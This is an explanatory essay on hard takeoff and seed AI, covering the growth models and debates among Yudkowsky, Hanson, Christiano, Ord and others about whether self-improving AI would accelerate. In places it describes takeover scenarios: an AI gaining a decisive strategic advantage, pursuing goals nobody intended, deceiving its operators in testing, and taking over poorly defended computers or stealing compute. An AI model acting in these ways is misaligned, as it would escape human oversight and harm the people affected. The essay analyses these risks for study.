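# Hard takeoff of a self-improving AI, and why it matters who handles it

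## What are a seed AI and a hard takeoff?

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical rise of an artificial intelligence (AI) from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days to months, too fast for people to respond while it happens. A seed AI is an AI built to improve its own design, so that its later abilities come mostly from its own work and not from its programmers. Early writers expected this kind of system to set off a hard takeoff. Both ideas go back to the British mathematician I. J. Good.

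Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument relies on repetition: a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is a better designer than the last. But the premises leave open how large each gain is and how long each round takes. Even if a machine could out-design every human, each further improvement could be harder than the one before, so "unquestionably" is too strong.

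Good was hopeful, and thought that human survival depended on building the machine early. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Many quotations leave out this condition, though Gizmodo reprints it.

### The seed AI

Good expected the first machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and sketched a theory of the brain to guide its makers. In the late 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, proposed instead to write a program that could take over its own design. The term "seed AI" dates from September 1998 or earlier. That month, in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky (1998) announced a half-finished design document to a mailing list and gave "The Art of Seed AIs" as one of its alternative titles. A year later, in *Re: seed AI* (1999), he said he had invented the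 term and defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite it.

Many programs can alter their own code, but a seed AI would also understand what its code does, so it could work out which changes would improve its thinking. When a reader asked what kind of simulated world a seed AI should grow up in, Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* (1999) that it didn't need an artificial one, because code was already its native environment.

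A seed AI could also start at a far lower level of intelligence than Good's machine, whose explosion begins once it has passed every human. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, describes a program with minimal intelligence that rewrites itself many times, reaching human level and then passing it. The default forecast in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length plan for making such a system benevolent, was that a single seed AI would become superintelligent and develop advanced technology about as fast as physical materials allow.

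In a seed AI, unlike in ordinary learning, the improver itself improves. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, called the ordinary kind "weak" self-improvement. In human culture, for example, each generation adds knowledge that makes further discoveries easier, but the brains making those discoveries stay much the same. In "strong" self-improvement, the discovering mind changes too. Yudkowsky thought this difference made past growth rates a poor guide, and expected a strong process either to fizzle out or to run away.

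### Self-improvement, explosion and takeoff

Writers use several neighbouring terms loosely, sometimes as synonyms, and the later arguments depend on keeping them apart.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI improves itself or builds a better successor, and the improved system then does the same. Ord uses the term very broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all of the work, cases where AI does all of it, and cases where the gains soon run out. So recursive self-improvement can happen without dramatic results.

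An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration in AI progress that occurs because AI does the research, so that years of advances happen in months or less. A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better algorithms, data and code while the stock of computer chips stays the same.

Takeoff is the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes a superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, which is a much higher bar than outdoing one expert. A hard takeoff takes days to months, and a soft takeoff takes years or decades. The boundary has moved over time. In *Creating Friendly AI*, a hard takeoff lasts weeks or hours, and "months or years" counts as slow. LessWrong's later entry on takeoff classes anything from minutes to months as hard. A six-month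 rise is slow by the first standard and hard by the second. The second is more useful here because the concern is whether people have time to notice the rise, agree on a response and carry it out, which few governments could do in six months.

People have used an older word, "singularity", for nearly all of these things. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, the word has mostly fallen out of use among researchers on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to have the goals and restraints its makers intend.

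### Fast, sudden and local

People who disagree about takeoff are often answering different questions, about its speed, its suddenness or its locality. Speed is how much calendar time the rise in AI ability takes. Suddenness concerns whether ability jumps away from its earlier trend or follows a smooth curve that eventually becomes very steep. Locality concerns whether the rise happens inside one project or across an economy in which many firms build on one another's work.

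The predictions of Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, show how easily the first two get confused. He is known for predicting a "slow takeoff", yet AISafety.info reports that he also thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely. "Slow" here means continuous, with growth that gives warning before it becomes extremely fast.

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had a debate centred on locality, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is slang for a hard takeoff.) Both expected very fast change eventually. Yudkowsky argued that it would come suddenly and from a single self-improving system, while Hanson expected something closer to the Industrial Revolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Hanson's view with the path from mechanical gears to the steam engine to the railway,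 in which different people made each invention and built on the ones before.

The answers can combine in any way, and the combination matters a good deal for who handles a takeoff. If the rise is fast but spread over a thousand firms, there may be no single handler to worry about. If it is local but takes fifteen years, one project pulls ahead, but everyone else has time to copy it, regulate it or stop it. Only a takeoff that is both fast and local leaves its handling to a few people. Suddenness affects how much warning they and everyone else would get.

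A hard takeoff could happen without self-improvement if human researchers stumbled on a change that produced a very large jump in an AI's ability. AISafety.info reports that Yudkowsky now thinks such jumps may come before self-improvement becomes important.

### From one program to a whole company

In the original picture, a single program edits its own source code. Current AI systems fit that picture badly because their abilities are stored in billions of numerical weights set by training. The code that runs those weights is short by comparison, and an AI that edited only this code would leave most of what it had learned untouched. A reader made much the same objection in 2008, in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay *Hard Takeoff*, arguing that a working AI's mind would probably consist of learned coefficients, which the AI might understand no better than people understand their own brains.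 The reader added that this did not rule out a hard takeoff, since the AI could still build a better successor.

In a similar loop today, AI systems run experiments, produce some of the training data for new models, and write and test the software that companies use to build them. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, described its own version in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). At first, people wrote all the code. Then they copied snippets from chatbots into their files. Now agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by themselves) run code and pass hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, called "closing the loop", agents would build and train their own successors. Anthropic says that it has not reached this stage and is not guaranteed to. Claude writes most of the company's code, but people still decide which problems are worth working on and which results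 to trust.

A loop like this can be recursive even if no single program rewrites itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes it as a system of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, and counts it as recursive only if the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. Handing more of the work to AI is not enough by itself. An AI that finds a cheaper way to train models has improved a product, but it may not have improved the research process. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reserves the term for research on the research process itself, and adds that it remains unclear how well current loops do this for frontier AI.

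It also matters who checks the changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and groups the systems partly by how their changes are checked. In some, a person reviews every change. In others, changes are tested automatically, for example by a test suite or a proof checker, and people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. Nearly all the work in the survey belongs to the second group. The survey covers leading companies' work only as far as they publish it, so it may well miss the most advanced cases.

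Agents that rewrite their own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, carry out part of the 1999 idea. The easiest part for such an agent to edit is its harness, which consists of the prompts, tools and memory that turn the model into an agent. These systems are not yet seed AIs by the strict definition, because their later abilities still depend heavily on human work.

A seed AI of the kind imagined in 2001 might have had a handful of programmers in charge, who would have built it, instructed it and chosen its values. A modern AI company has thousands of employees, as well as investors, customers and a government with its own interest in the product, so the people who train the system may not be the people who give it orders.

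### Why it might matter who handles it

The claim that the handler decides the outcome rests on an argument in four steps.

1. Self-improvement may accelerate. If AI speeds up AI research, the research yields better AI systems and allows more of them to run, and these speed up the research again.
2. The first system through may gain a lead that nobody can answer. Ord notes that rapid self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI and a rival only a few months behind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a large enough lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that its holder could take control of the world if it chose to. A holder that did so, and that no rival could then challenge, would be what Bostrom calls a singleton.
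3. The system's goals may then be fixed. Nobody outside would have the power to correct them, and the rise would have been too quick for anyone to learn from the mistakes of weaker versions. Yudkowsky's rule for this situation, in *Creating Friendly AI*, was "Get it right the first time".
4. The outcome therefore depends on who handled the takeoff.

Each of the first three steps is only a possibility. If each had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be one in eight. People who take the argument seriously usually reply that the stakes are large enough to make up for this. Yudkowsky compared an AI that could affect billions of lives with one that runs a city's traffic and is responsible for a few million. By simple arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of the first deserves as much weight as the certainty of the second. Yudkowsky disclaimed the strict arithmetic but argued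 that planning should consider the stakes as well as the probability. That is a good reason to examine the steps, but it isn't evidence that any of them is true.

The word "who" in the last step has three meanings.

"Who handles it" can mean the people and the organisation that design and train the system. Suppose two companies are close to a takeoff, and both find signs in testing that their systems deceive their operators. One stops to investigate and the other carries on. Anthropic warns of this sort of case when it says that a slowdown could backfire if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up".

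It can mean the controllers, the people whose instructions the system follows. A careful company might build a perfectly obedient system, and a head of government might then take control and order it to make elections unwinnable for anyone else. The builders' care would not prevent this, because the system would be working as designed. Good's docile machine would not solve this problem, because it would obey whoever controlled it.

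It can also mean the AI itself, acting on its own values. Yudkowsky's ideal in 2001 was a "truly perfect" Friendly AI that would do the right thing even if all its programmers were mistaken about what that was. The same independence is frightening in a system whose training gave it goals that nobody intended, because it would steer the outcome toward those goals however careful its builders had been and whoever believed they were giving the orders.

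## Why did early writers expect self-improvement to run away?

The best-known defence of the first step, that self-improvement may accelerate, is Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on hard takeoff. He started from the difference between simple and compound interest. If an investor puts £100 into bonds that pay 10% a year and spends the interest, her total earnings follow a straight line, y = mt, where t is time and m is the yearly payment. After 50 years she has earned £500. If she instead buys more bonds with every payment, her holdings grow in proportion to their size. The equation is then dy/dt = my, where y is her holdings and m is the interest rate, and the solution is an exponential curve, y = e^(mt) for each pound invested. With continuous reinvestment, her £100 grows to about £14,800 in the same 50 years.

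Yudkowsky had earlier called this kind of reinvestment "strong" self-improvement. Evolution did not work this way, because the larger brains of early humans did not make natural selection more effective. An AI that improved its own thinking would also get better at making further improvements. Yudkowsky expected this process either to peter out quickly, because each improvement led to too few others, or to explode. A soft takeoff would require further improvements to get harder to find at almost exactly the rate the AI got better at finding them. He called this narrow condition the "soft takeoff keyhole" and thought an AI was unlikely to meet it.

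### Four sources of a jump

Yudkowsky also listed events that could make an AI's ability leap, some of which did not depend on the feedback loop at all.

One reason was that the design of minds might have a hidden threshold. Yudkowsky put the DNA shared by humans and chimpanzees at 95%, yet only humans build cities and do science. Perhaps a nearly complete mind does little until its last part is added. Yudkowsky said that the comparison only "lightly suggests" this. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated long enough ago for many complex adaptations to build up, and an AI designed by programmers might not follow evolution's path.

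Another was a sudden gain in computing power. An AI on a thousand processors might need 50 years to carry out the improvements it already has in mind, but it could take over poorly defended computers across the internet or rent a bigger cluster. Yudkowsky supposed that 10,000 times the computing power might make it only ten times faster at improving itself. That would still cut the 50 years to five, and each later improvement would have more hardware to run on. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile. The atoms behave as before, but a neutron in a larger pile is more likely to hit another atom before it escapes, and at some size the chain reaction sustains itself. The argument applies only to an AI that is already improving itself. Yudkowsky said he would not fear Cyc, a long-running attempt to write down common sense by hand, even on a computer the size of the Moon.

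Hardware might also have run ahead of software. A processor in 2008 performed about two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. If computers were already fast enough for high-grade thinking and lacked only the right program, whoever found it would bring thought up to computer speed almost at once. A reader objected that the brain gets its power from billions of neurons working in parallel, so clock speed is a poor guide to which computes more. The objection holds for total computation, but a high clock speed still helps when each step of a problem depends on the one before.

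Yudkowsky expected the "real FOOM" when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. It would need to be able to rewrite the field's standard textbook, not just edit its own code. A reader pointed out that this could weaken the case that takeoff would come as a surprise, since an AI might need years or decades of visible progress to get that far.

### Returns on reinvestment

Any of these events could give an AI a single boost in ability. How much it improves after that depends on how much further improvement it gets from using its gains to improve itself. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) made this the central question and explained it using k, a number from nuclear physics. In a uranium pile, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. For an AI, we can think of it as the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible.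 If k is 0.5, one improvement leads to half of another, then a quarter, and the total never passes two. If k is 0.9, the total approaches ten, and if k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

Yudkowsky's example was the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. They pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the reactor a little at a time. After each pull, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. After the last pull, it kept rising, doubling every two minutes, until they shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. Fourteen doublings multiply the count by about 16,000, though each fission caused an average of only 1.0006 further fissions.

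At k = 1.0006, a neutron population needs about 1,155 generations to double. In Fermi's pile this took two minutes, because 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, and the population could not grow without them. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the population would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a runaway process therefore depends on both k and the generation time, which is how long one turn of the loop takes. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent and do not look for ways around a control rod.

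He described three cases:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each extra unit of ability costs exponentially more effort. If a million units of work return their natural logarithm, the AI gets back 13.8 units. Reinvesting those raises the next return by about one part in a million.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its gains, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
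- **Explosion (k well above 1, with a short generation time).** The AI improves its code and buys, rents or steals existing computers, so it does not have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky favoured the third case, mainly because of evidence from human evolution. If intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, the later stages should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. But *Homo erectus* did not take ten times as long to become *Homo sapiens* as *Australopithecus* had taken to become *Homo erectus*. He also argued from brain size. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had brought little benefit, a more efficient brain design should have led to smaller brains that did the same work with less energy. Instead, brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which suggests that better designs made additional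 brain tissue more valuable.

This is decent evidence against the most pessimistic version of the fizzle, in which every gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware. It is much weaker evidence about the size of k. Yudkowsky conceded that we learn "very little quantitatively" from brain sizes about what a larger brain with the same design would gain. He also took seriously the objection that much of the human advantage came from crossing a threshold once, when people began to pass on knowledge through language. An AI trained on human writing starts past that threshold and can't gain from crossing it again. Yudkowsky answered that a species as young as ours had probably not crossed all the important thresholds, and that the ability to rewrite one's own mind looked like another.

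Other histories show different patterns of growth. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in rating, although better algorithms have also produced large gains on weaker hardware. The number of scientific papers grows exponentially, while the rate of scientific progress, on a cynical view that Yudkowsky shared, stays about constant. He concluded that no single growth law covered all these cases and that someone would have to model the underlying causes. In a naive calculation, computers double in speed after 18 months, then after nine, then after four and a half, and become infinitely fast after 36 months. He did not believe that figure, and predicted only that faster researchers should beat the old trend.

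### How narrow is the keyhole?

The compound-interest equation does not support the claim that a closed loop must fizzle or explode. A reader of the 2008 essay noticed that m can take any value, and that a soft takeoff doesn't require a special one. Ability doubles about every ten years if m is 0.07 a year, every year if it is 0.7, and nearly every day if it is 250. Growth is exponential in all three cases. To get Yudkowsky's result, m has to rise or fall as the AI improves, and the essay gave no way to measure whether it would.

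Yudkowsky replied that an AI's growth could take almost any length of time, and only a few of those lengths would seem gradual to us. He compared this to temperature. Most of the universe is far too hot or far too cold for people, but someone who had only lived on Earth might think mild temperatures were normal. He expected an AI to improve either so slowly that it looked stuck or so fast that nobody could keep up.

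This argument would hold only if we knew nothing about where the process begins, and we know that human researchers build the first self-improving systems, on machines from human factories and with money from a human economy. Another reader argued similarly at the time that AI would be tied to the human timescale at the start and perhaps for the first decade. Growth that begins at a human pace has to pass through human timescales. It might do so quickly, but the small size of the target does not show that it would.

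Another objection was that a mind might consist mostly of learned data. Those who raised it predicted that every improvement would make the mind more complicated, and that its complexity might grow faster than its ability to understand itself. A further objection was that thinking is not enough to produce knowledge. An AI could form many hypotheses about physics, but it would still have to test them, and some tests need something like the Large Hadron Collider. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that people greatly overestimate how much observation a capable mind needs. They may be right about some subjects, but in AI research a new training method often has to be tried before anyone knows whether it works, so even a brilliant AI researcher would have to wait for results.

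### Would a weaker version come first?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, questioned whether any jump was likely. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), she distinguished a sudden jump around human level from an intelligence explosion, which a jump might set off. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) reviewed the arguments for a jump around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities. It measured jumps by how many years of earlier progress a single advance equalled. Jumps of more than about ten years were rare. The researchers had verified around five across all of technology, though their search was unfinished.

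A low base rate should make us sceptical, but it can't settle the matter if AI differs from other technologies, so AI Impacts examined the proposed differences. If more hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it as they approached human-level AI, so they would have no large reserve left to add. If one simple discovery could produce intelligence, we would still need to explain why it would cause a large jump, since few of the many simple discoveries people have made did so. Positive feedback loops are also common, and very few become fast and lasting enough to dominate the world. AI Impacts said it would take the feedback argument more seriously if quantitative models predicted very fast growth. It also accepted that a smooth feedback loop could look much like a jump to the people living through it.

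Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gave a more direct reason to expect gradual progress. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will probably build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly powerful AI would itself transform the world. Christiano therefore forecast that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that his gradual takeoff is still much faster than any mainstream view predicts, and Astral Codex Ten reports that he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

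Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the chimpanzee case in a long written exchange. Christiano argued that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution never selected for it, whereas AI developers work hard to make even their weaker systems useful. Yudkowsky answered that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change to an ape's brain had produced a mind able to master a huge range of new subjects. He concluded that designs like that must exist, so AI developers could stumble on one too.

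*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* gives a different explanation of the human leap. When an animal dies, nearly everything it learned is lost, and only slight changes in the genes reach the next generation. Culture let humans pass on much more of what they learned, which could produce a sudden rise in ability without a sudden improvement in the brain. AI developers already keep their data, code and trained models from one generation to the next, so they have no similar loss to prevent. I think this weakens the chimpanzee comparison considerably, though AI may still have thresholds of its own.

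The two men also disagreed about self-improvement. Christiano expected AI to be mediocre at improving itself before it became great at it. Yudkowsky replied that in a feedback loop a small difference in quality can produce a huge difference in results, as when a multiplication factor rises from 0.999 to 1.001.

He is right about the long run, but the difference between a k just below 1 and a k just above 1 takes many rounds to become large. Starting from one improvement, 1,000 rounds produce a total of about 630 improvements if k is 0.999 and about 1,700 if k is 1.001. After 10,000 rounds, the totals are about 1,000 and 22 million. Those 10,000 rounds take one second if each lasts a ten-thousandth of a second, as in a uranium pile, but more than 800 years if each lasts a month. A process with slow rounds will therefore look gradual at first after it crosses the threshold, unless k keeps rising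 well past 1.

Christiano similarly argued that if AI's contribution to research grows smoothly, it should overtake the human contribution when the two are about equally fast. Progress would then be doubling in about a year, and he asked why AI should overtake people only once it could double its ability in ten seconds. He still expected AI research to accelerate afterwards, perhaps doubling in speed after six months and again three months later. He also allowed for a hard takeoff if people avoided using AI in AI research and then suddenly changed their minds.

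### What carries over to trained AI

Companies now build AI by running a learning algorithm over enormous amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips. Some of the assumptions of 2008 fit this well. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and more chips make each better algorithm more useful. AI systems also do a growing share of AI research, though they took it on gradually. In 2021 Christiano expected a series of poor coding assistants, each somewhat better than the last, to speed up programming well before any takeoff. Anthropic's account of going from copied snippets to agents that write most of its code closely matches this. It supports Christiano's view of the period before a takeoff, but Yudkowsky's claim about what happens after the threshold remains open.

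The idea of a large stock of idle hardware fits less well, because developers already train on the biggest clusters they can afford, and home computers scattered across the internet are a poor substitute for chips with fast connections between them. Yudkowsky had expected progress to come mostly from algorithms, but he also considered a project that used huge amounts of hardware from the beginning. Its AI might be hard to speed up with more machines, but any improvement to its algorithms would take effect across all that hardware at once.

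Some idle capacity does appear when training ends. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so the same chips can run many copies. AI Impacts replied that those copies would mostly replace slightly worse software already in use, so the advance would be smaller than it sounds.

The early assumption that fits current AI worst is that an AI can quickly edit its own mind. A trained model's ability lies mostly in its weights, so a much better model usually requires a new training run. The loop can still run through successors, but each round that needs retraining takes weeks or months instead of moments. If each round took a month and k were 1.1, the pace of improvement would double about every seven months. If k were 2, it would rise 64-fold in six months. Rounds that change only an agent's tools and prompts can be much shorter because they need no retraining,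 but they don't improve the underlying model.

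## Under what conditions does self-improvement accelerate?

Yudkowsky's compound-interest equation left open whether an AI's growth rate would rise or fall as it improved. That depends on two opposing effects. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which speeds up research. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares the two effects with an example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the next one takes six, which the two AIs need three months to write. The doubling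 after that takes 18, which four AIs need four and a half months to write, so progress slows.

If each doubling instead requires only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half, and every later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. An endless series of doublings would then fit into eight months. The dividing line is a factor of exactly two, where the workforce grows just fast enough to keep up and every doubling takes two months.

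### The growth equation

The standard model uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. In Ord's notation, it is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology. For AI it usually stands for software efficiency, meaning how much work a given amount of computing power can do. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is.

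The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how much researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.75, they make progress 1.68 times as fast, and if it is 0.4, only 1.32 times. The exponent β (beta) reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the proportional growth rate, δ L^λ / A^β. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of efficiency cuts this rate by 29%.

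When the researchers are people, growth slows down unless their number keeps rising. When AI does all the research, the number of researchers depends on the software itself. It is L = CA, where C is the computing power available for research, so doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the workforce. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

In a software intelligence explosion, C stays fixed, so the shape of A's growth curve depends only on the exponent p = 1 + λ − β. Ord calls this exponent r, but most other writers use r for the ratio λ/β. If p is 1, A grows exponentially. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if p is above 1, each takes less time.

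The exponent is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, or equivalently, whenever r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the returns to research effort, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the AI workforce, so if r is above 1, each turn of the loop adds more research than the last turn required. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

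*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition that also covers cases where people still do part of the research. Progress accelerates, even with a fixed number of people and chips, if a 1% rise in A increases the speed of improvement by more than 1% in total, adding up all the routes by which A feeds back into research. In Jones's model, this total is p when AI does all the research.

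The total can also change as the AI improves, so an acceleration may be only a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training would be only twice as efficient, and the acceleration would end unless AI learned to improve the other process too.

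### Two worked cases

Suppose β is 0.5 and efficiency starts out growing at a rate of one doubling a year. If λ is 0.75, then p is 1.25 and the solution is A = (1 − t/5.77)^(−4), with t in years. Each doubling takes about 84% as long as the one before, and the curve becomes vertical after about 5.8 years. If λ is 0.4, then p is 0.9 and the solution is A = (1 + t/14.4)^10. Efficiency still grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. The table compares both cases with steady exponential growth.

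| | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.8 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Exponent, p | 0.9 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Efficiency after 1 year | 1.95 times | 2 times | 2.14 times |
| Efficiency after 3 years | 6.6 times | 8 times | 19 times |
| Efficiency after 5 years | 20 times | 32 times | 3,100 times |
| Doubling time at year 5 | 1.35 years | 1 year | about 7 weeks |

After the first year, the most explosive case is only about 10% ahead of the slowest. Existing estimates of AI progress are much less precise than that, so someone watching the first year could not tell which case they were seeing. Ord warns that any process near the borderline has this problem, and adds that returns measured over a limited period cannot show whether growth will continue in the same way.

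Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. Both cases start at one doubling a year, but progress could start much faster once AI takes over the research, because the workforce would suddenly be much larger. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems. The leading companies now employ thousands. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the last, yet efficiency still rises about 30-fold in under a year. Governments might be unable to respond to a rise that fast, so a hard takeoff doesn't strictly require acceleration.

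*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a reproduction number, much like Yudkowsky's k, to separate the speed of progress from its acceleration. This number compares how much an improvement raises later research productivity with how much harder further progress becomes. In Burtsev's simplest model, extra staff, money or chips can speed up progress without changing the number, so rapid progress is poor evidence of a runaway loop.

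In Burtsev's model, a group of companies can have a runaway loop together even if none would have one alone. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.8 further improvements at the same company and 0.3 at the other. The 0.8 would be too low for a runaway loop at either company alone, but each improvement leads to 1.1 more across the pair, so their combined progress would feed on itself. Self-improvement could therefore accelerate across an industry, as Hanson expected, without any single company pulling away.

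### Improvement comes in rounds

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every discovery immediately enlarged the AI workforce. But a better training method can't do that until someone has trained a model with it. Ord therefore models the loop as a series of separate rounds, each with its own generation time.

If every round of self-improvement takes the same time, the AI's ability always remains finite. Suppose each round adds the square of the AI's current ability. An ability of 2 becomes 6, then 42, then 1,806, then more than three million. In the continuous equation, the same rule (p = 2) makes ability infinite at a definite date. But with one round a month, ability after a year is enormous and still finite, because there have been only 12 rounds and each added a finite amount.

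Ord proves that growth in rounds reaches a vertical asymptote only if ability grows without bound and the rounds shorten so fast that infinitely many of them take a finite total time. It isn't enough for the length of a round to approach zero. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time has no limit, although it takes more than 12,000 rounds to pass ten years. If each round takes half as long as the one before, the total is finite.

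The size of each gain matters surprisingly little. Even if every round adds the same small amount, capability can grow without limit in a finite period, provided infinitely many rounds fit into it. But large gains don't guarantee shorter rounds, as *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes.

Ord's example comes from Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... adds up to four years, at which point computers would be infinitely fast.

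*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) models growth when people keep buying AI researchers as computing gets cheaper. Growth becomes infinite at an "infinity point" that falls anywhere from under five years to more than 21 years after the start, depending on how much they spend. Solomonoff thought the infinity meant the equations would break down, but he still considered a 100-fold increase in the scientific community very likely within about 11 years.

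Now suppose that no doubling in the series can take less than three months. The first three doublings still take three and a half years, and each later one takes three months. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start instead of infinitely fast. Their speed then rises 16-fold every year, reaching about 500 times the original after five years and 8,000 times after six. At the original pace of one doubling every two years, they would be only eight times as fast after six years. Even with the three-month minimum, growth is far too fast for most institutions to follow.

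If the same floor applied to the first worked case, so that each doubling of efficiency needed a round of at least three months, growth would fall below the original curve after eight doublings, about 4.3 years in. Efficiency would then grow 16-fold a year, instead of the curve becoming vertical at 5.8 years.

The minimum time for a round of improvement depends on the kind of improvement. Ord's examples range from seconds for new prompts and tools to decades for a successor to today's chip-making machines, and he expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon unless the slower ones advance too. Forethought suggests that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model. Forethought concludes that training times could approach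 zero as long as each run was somewhat faster than the last. Ord's theorem shows that getting faster each time isn't enough for an asymptote, because training times could also level off at a week, or shrink too slowly.

Ord thinks an explosion might well go through several phases. At first, efficiency grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, rounds of improvement get shorter and growth accelerates. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off as the system nears some limit. That limit might come from the laws of physics, but it could also come much earlier, from the available training data or the type of algorithm.

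An AI's ability could also grow at an ever-faster rate without becoming infinite at any date, for example by rising 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on. On Ord's analysis, this is the normal result of strong feedback with a minimum generation time. Few if any researchers expect a literal infinity, and the danger doesn't depend on one. If AI made research ten times as fast and research then stayed at that speed, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and assumes that the explosion would eventually fizzle out.

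All these calculations apply only once AI does most of the research. Yudkowsky made much the same point in 2001, after a reader applied his series of halving times to the computers of the day and worked out that progress would become infinitely fast in March 2004.

### More AI researchers or better ones?

The step L = CA accounts for the number of AI researchers but not their ability. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, but none of the copies is any better at research. Ord says the equation really describes a "labour explosion". He regards it as a sort of lower bound, because the AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

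According to Chan and colleagues, the same equation holds when improved training produces a more capable AI instead of more copies, as long as the gain has the same effect as a proportional increase in the number of researchers. They call this assumption "potentially questionable". The effect could be larger, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers might be unable to replace one genius.

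Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that in the standard model, a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and splits AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much of that work it can do with a given amount of computing power. Writing better code with the same computing power counts as a gain in efficiency, because the AI could already write code.

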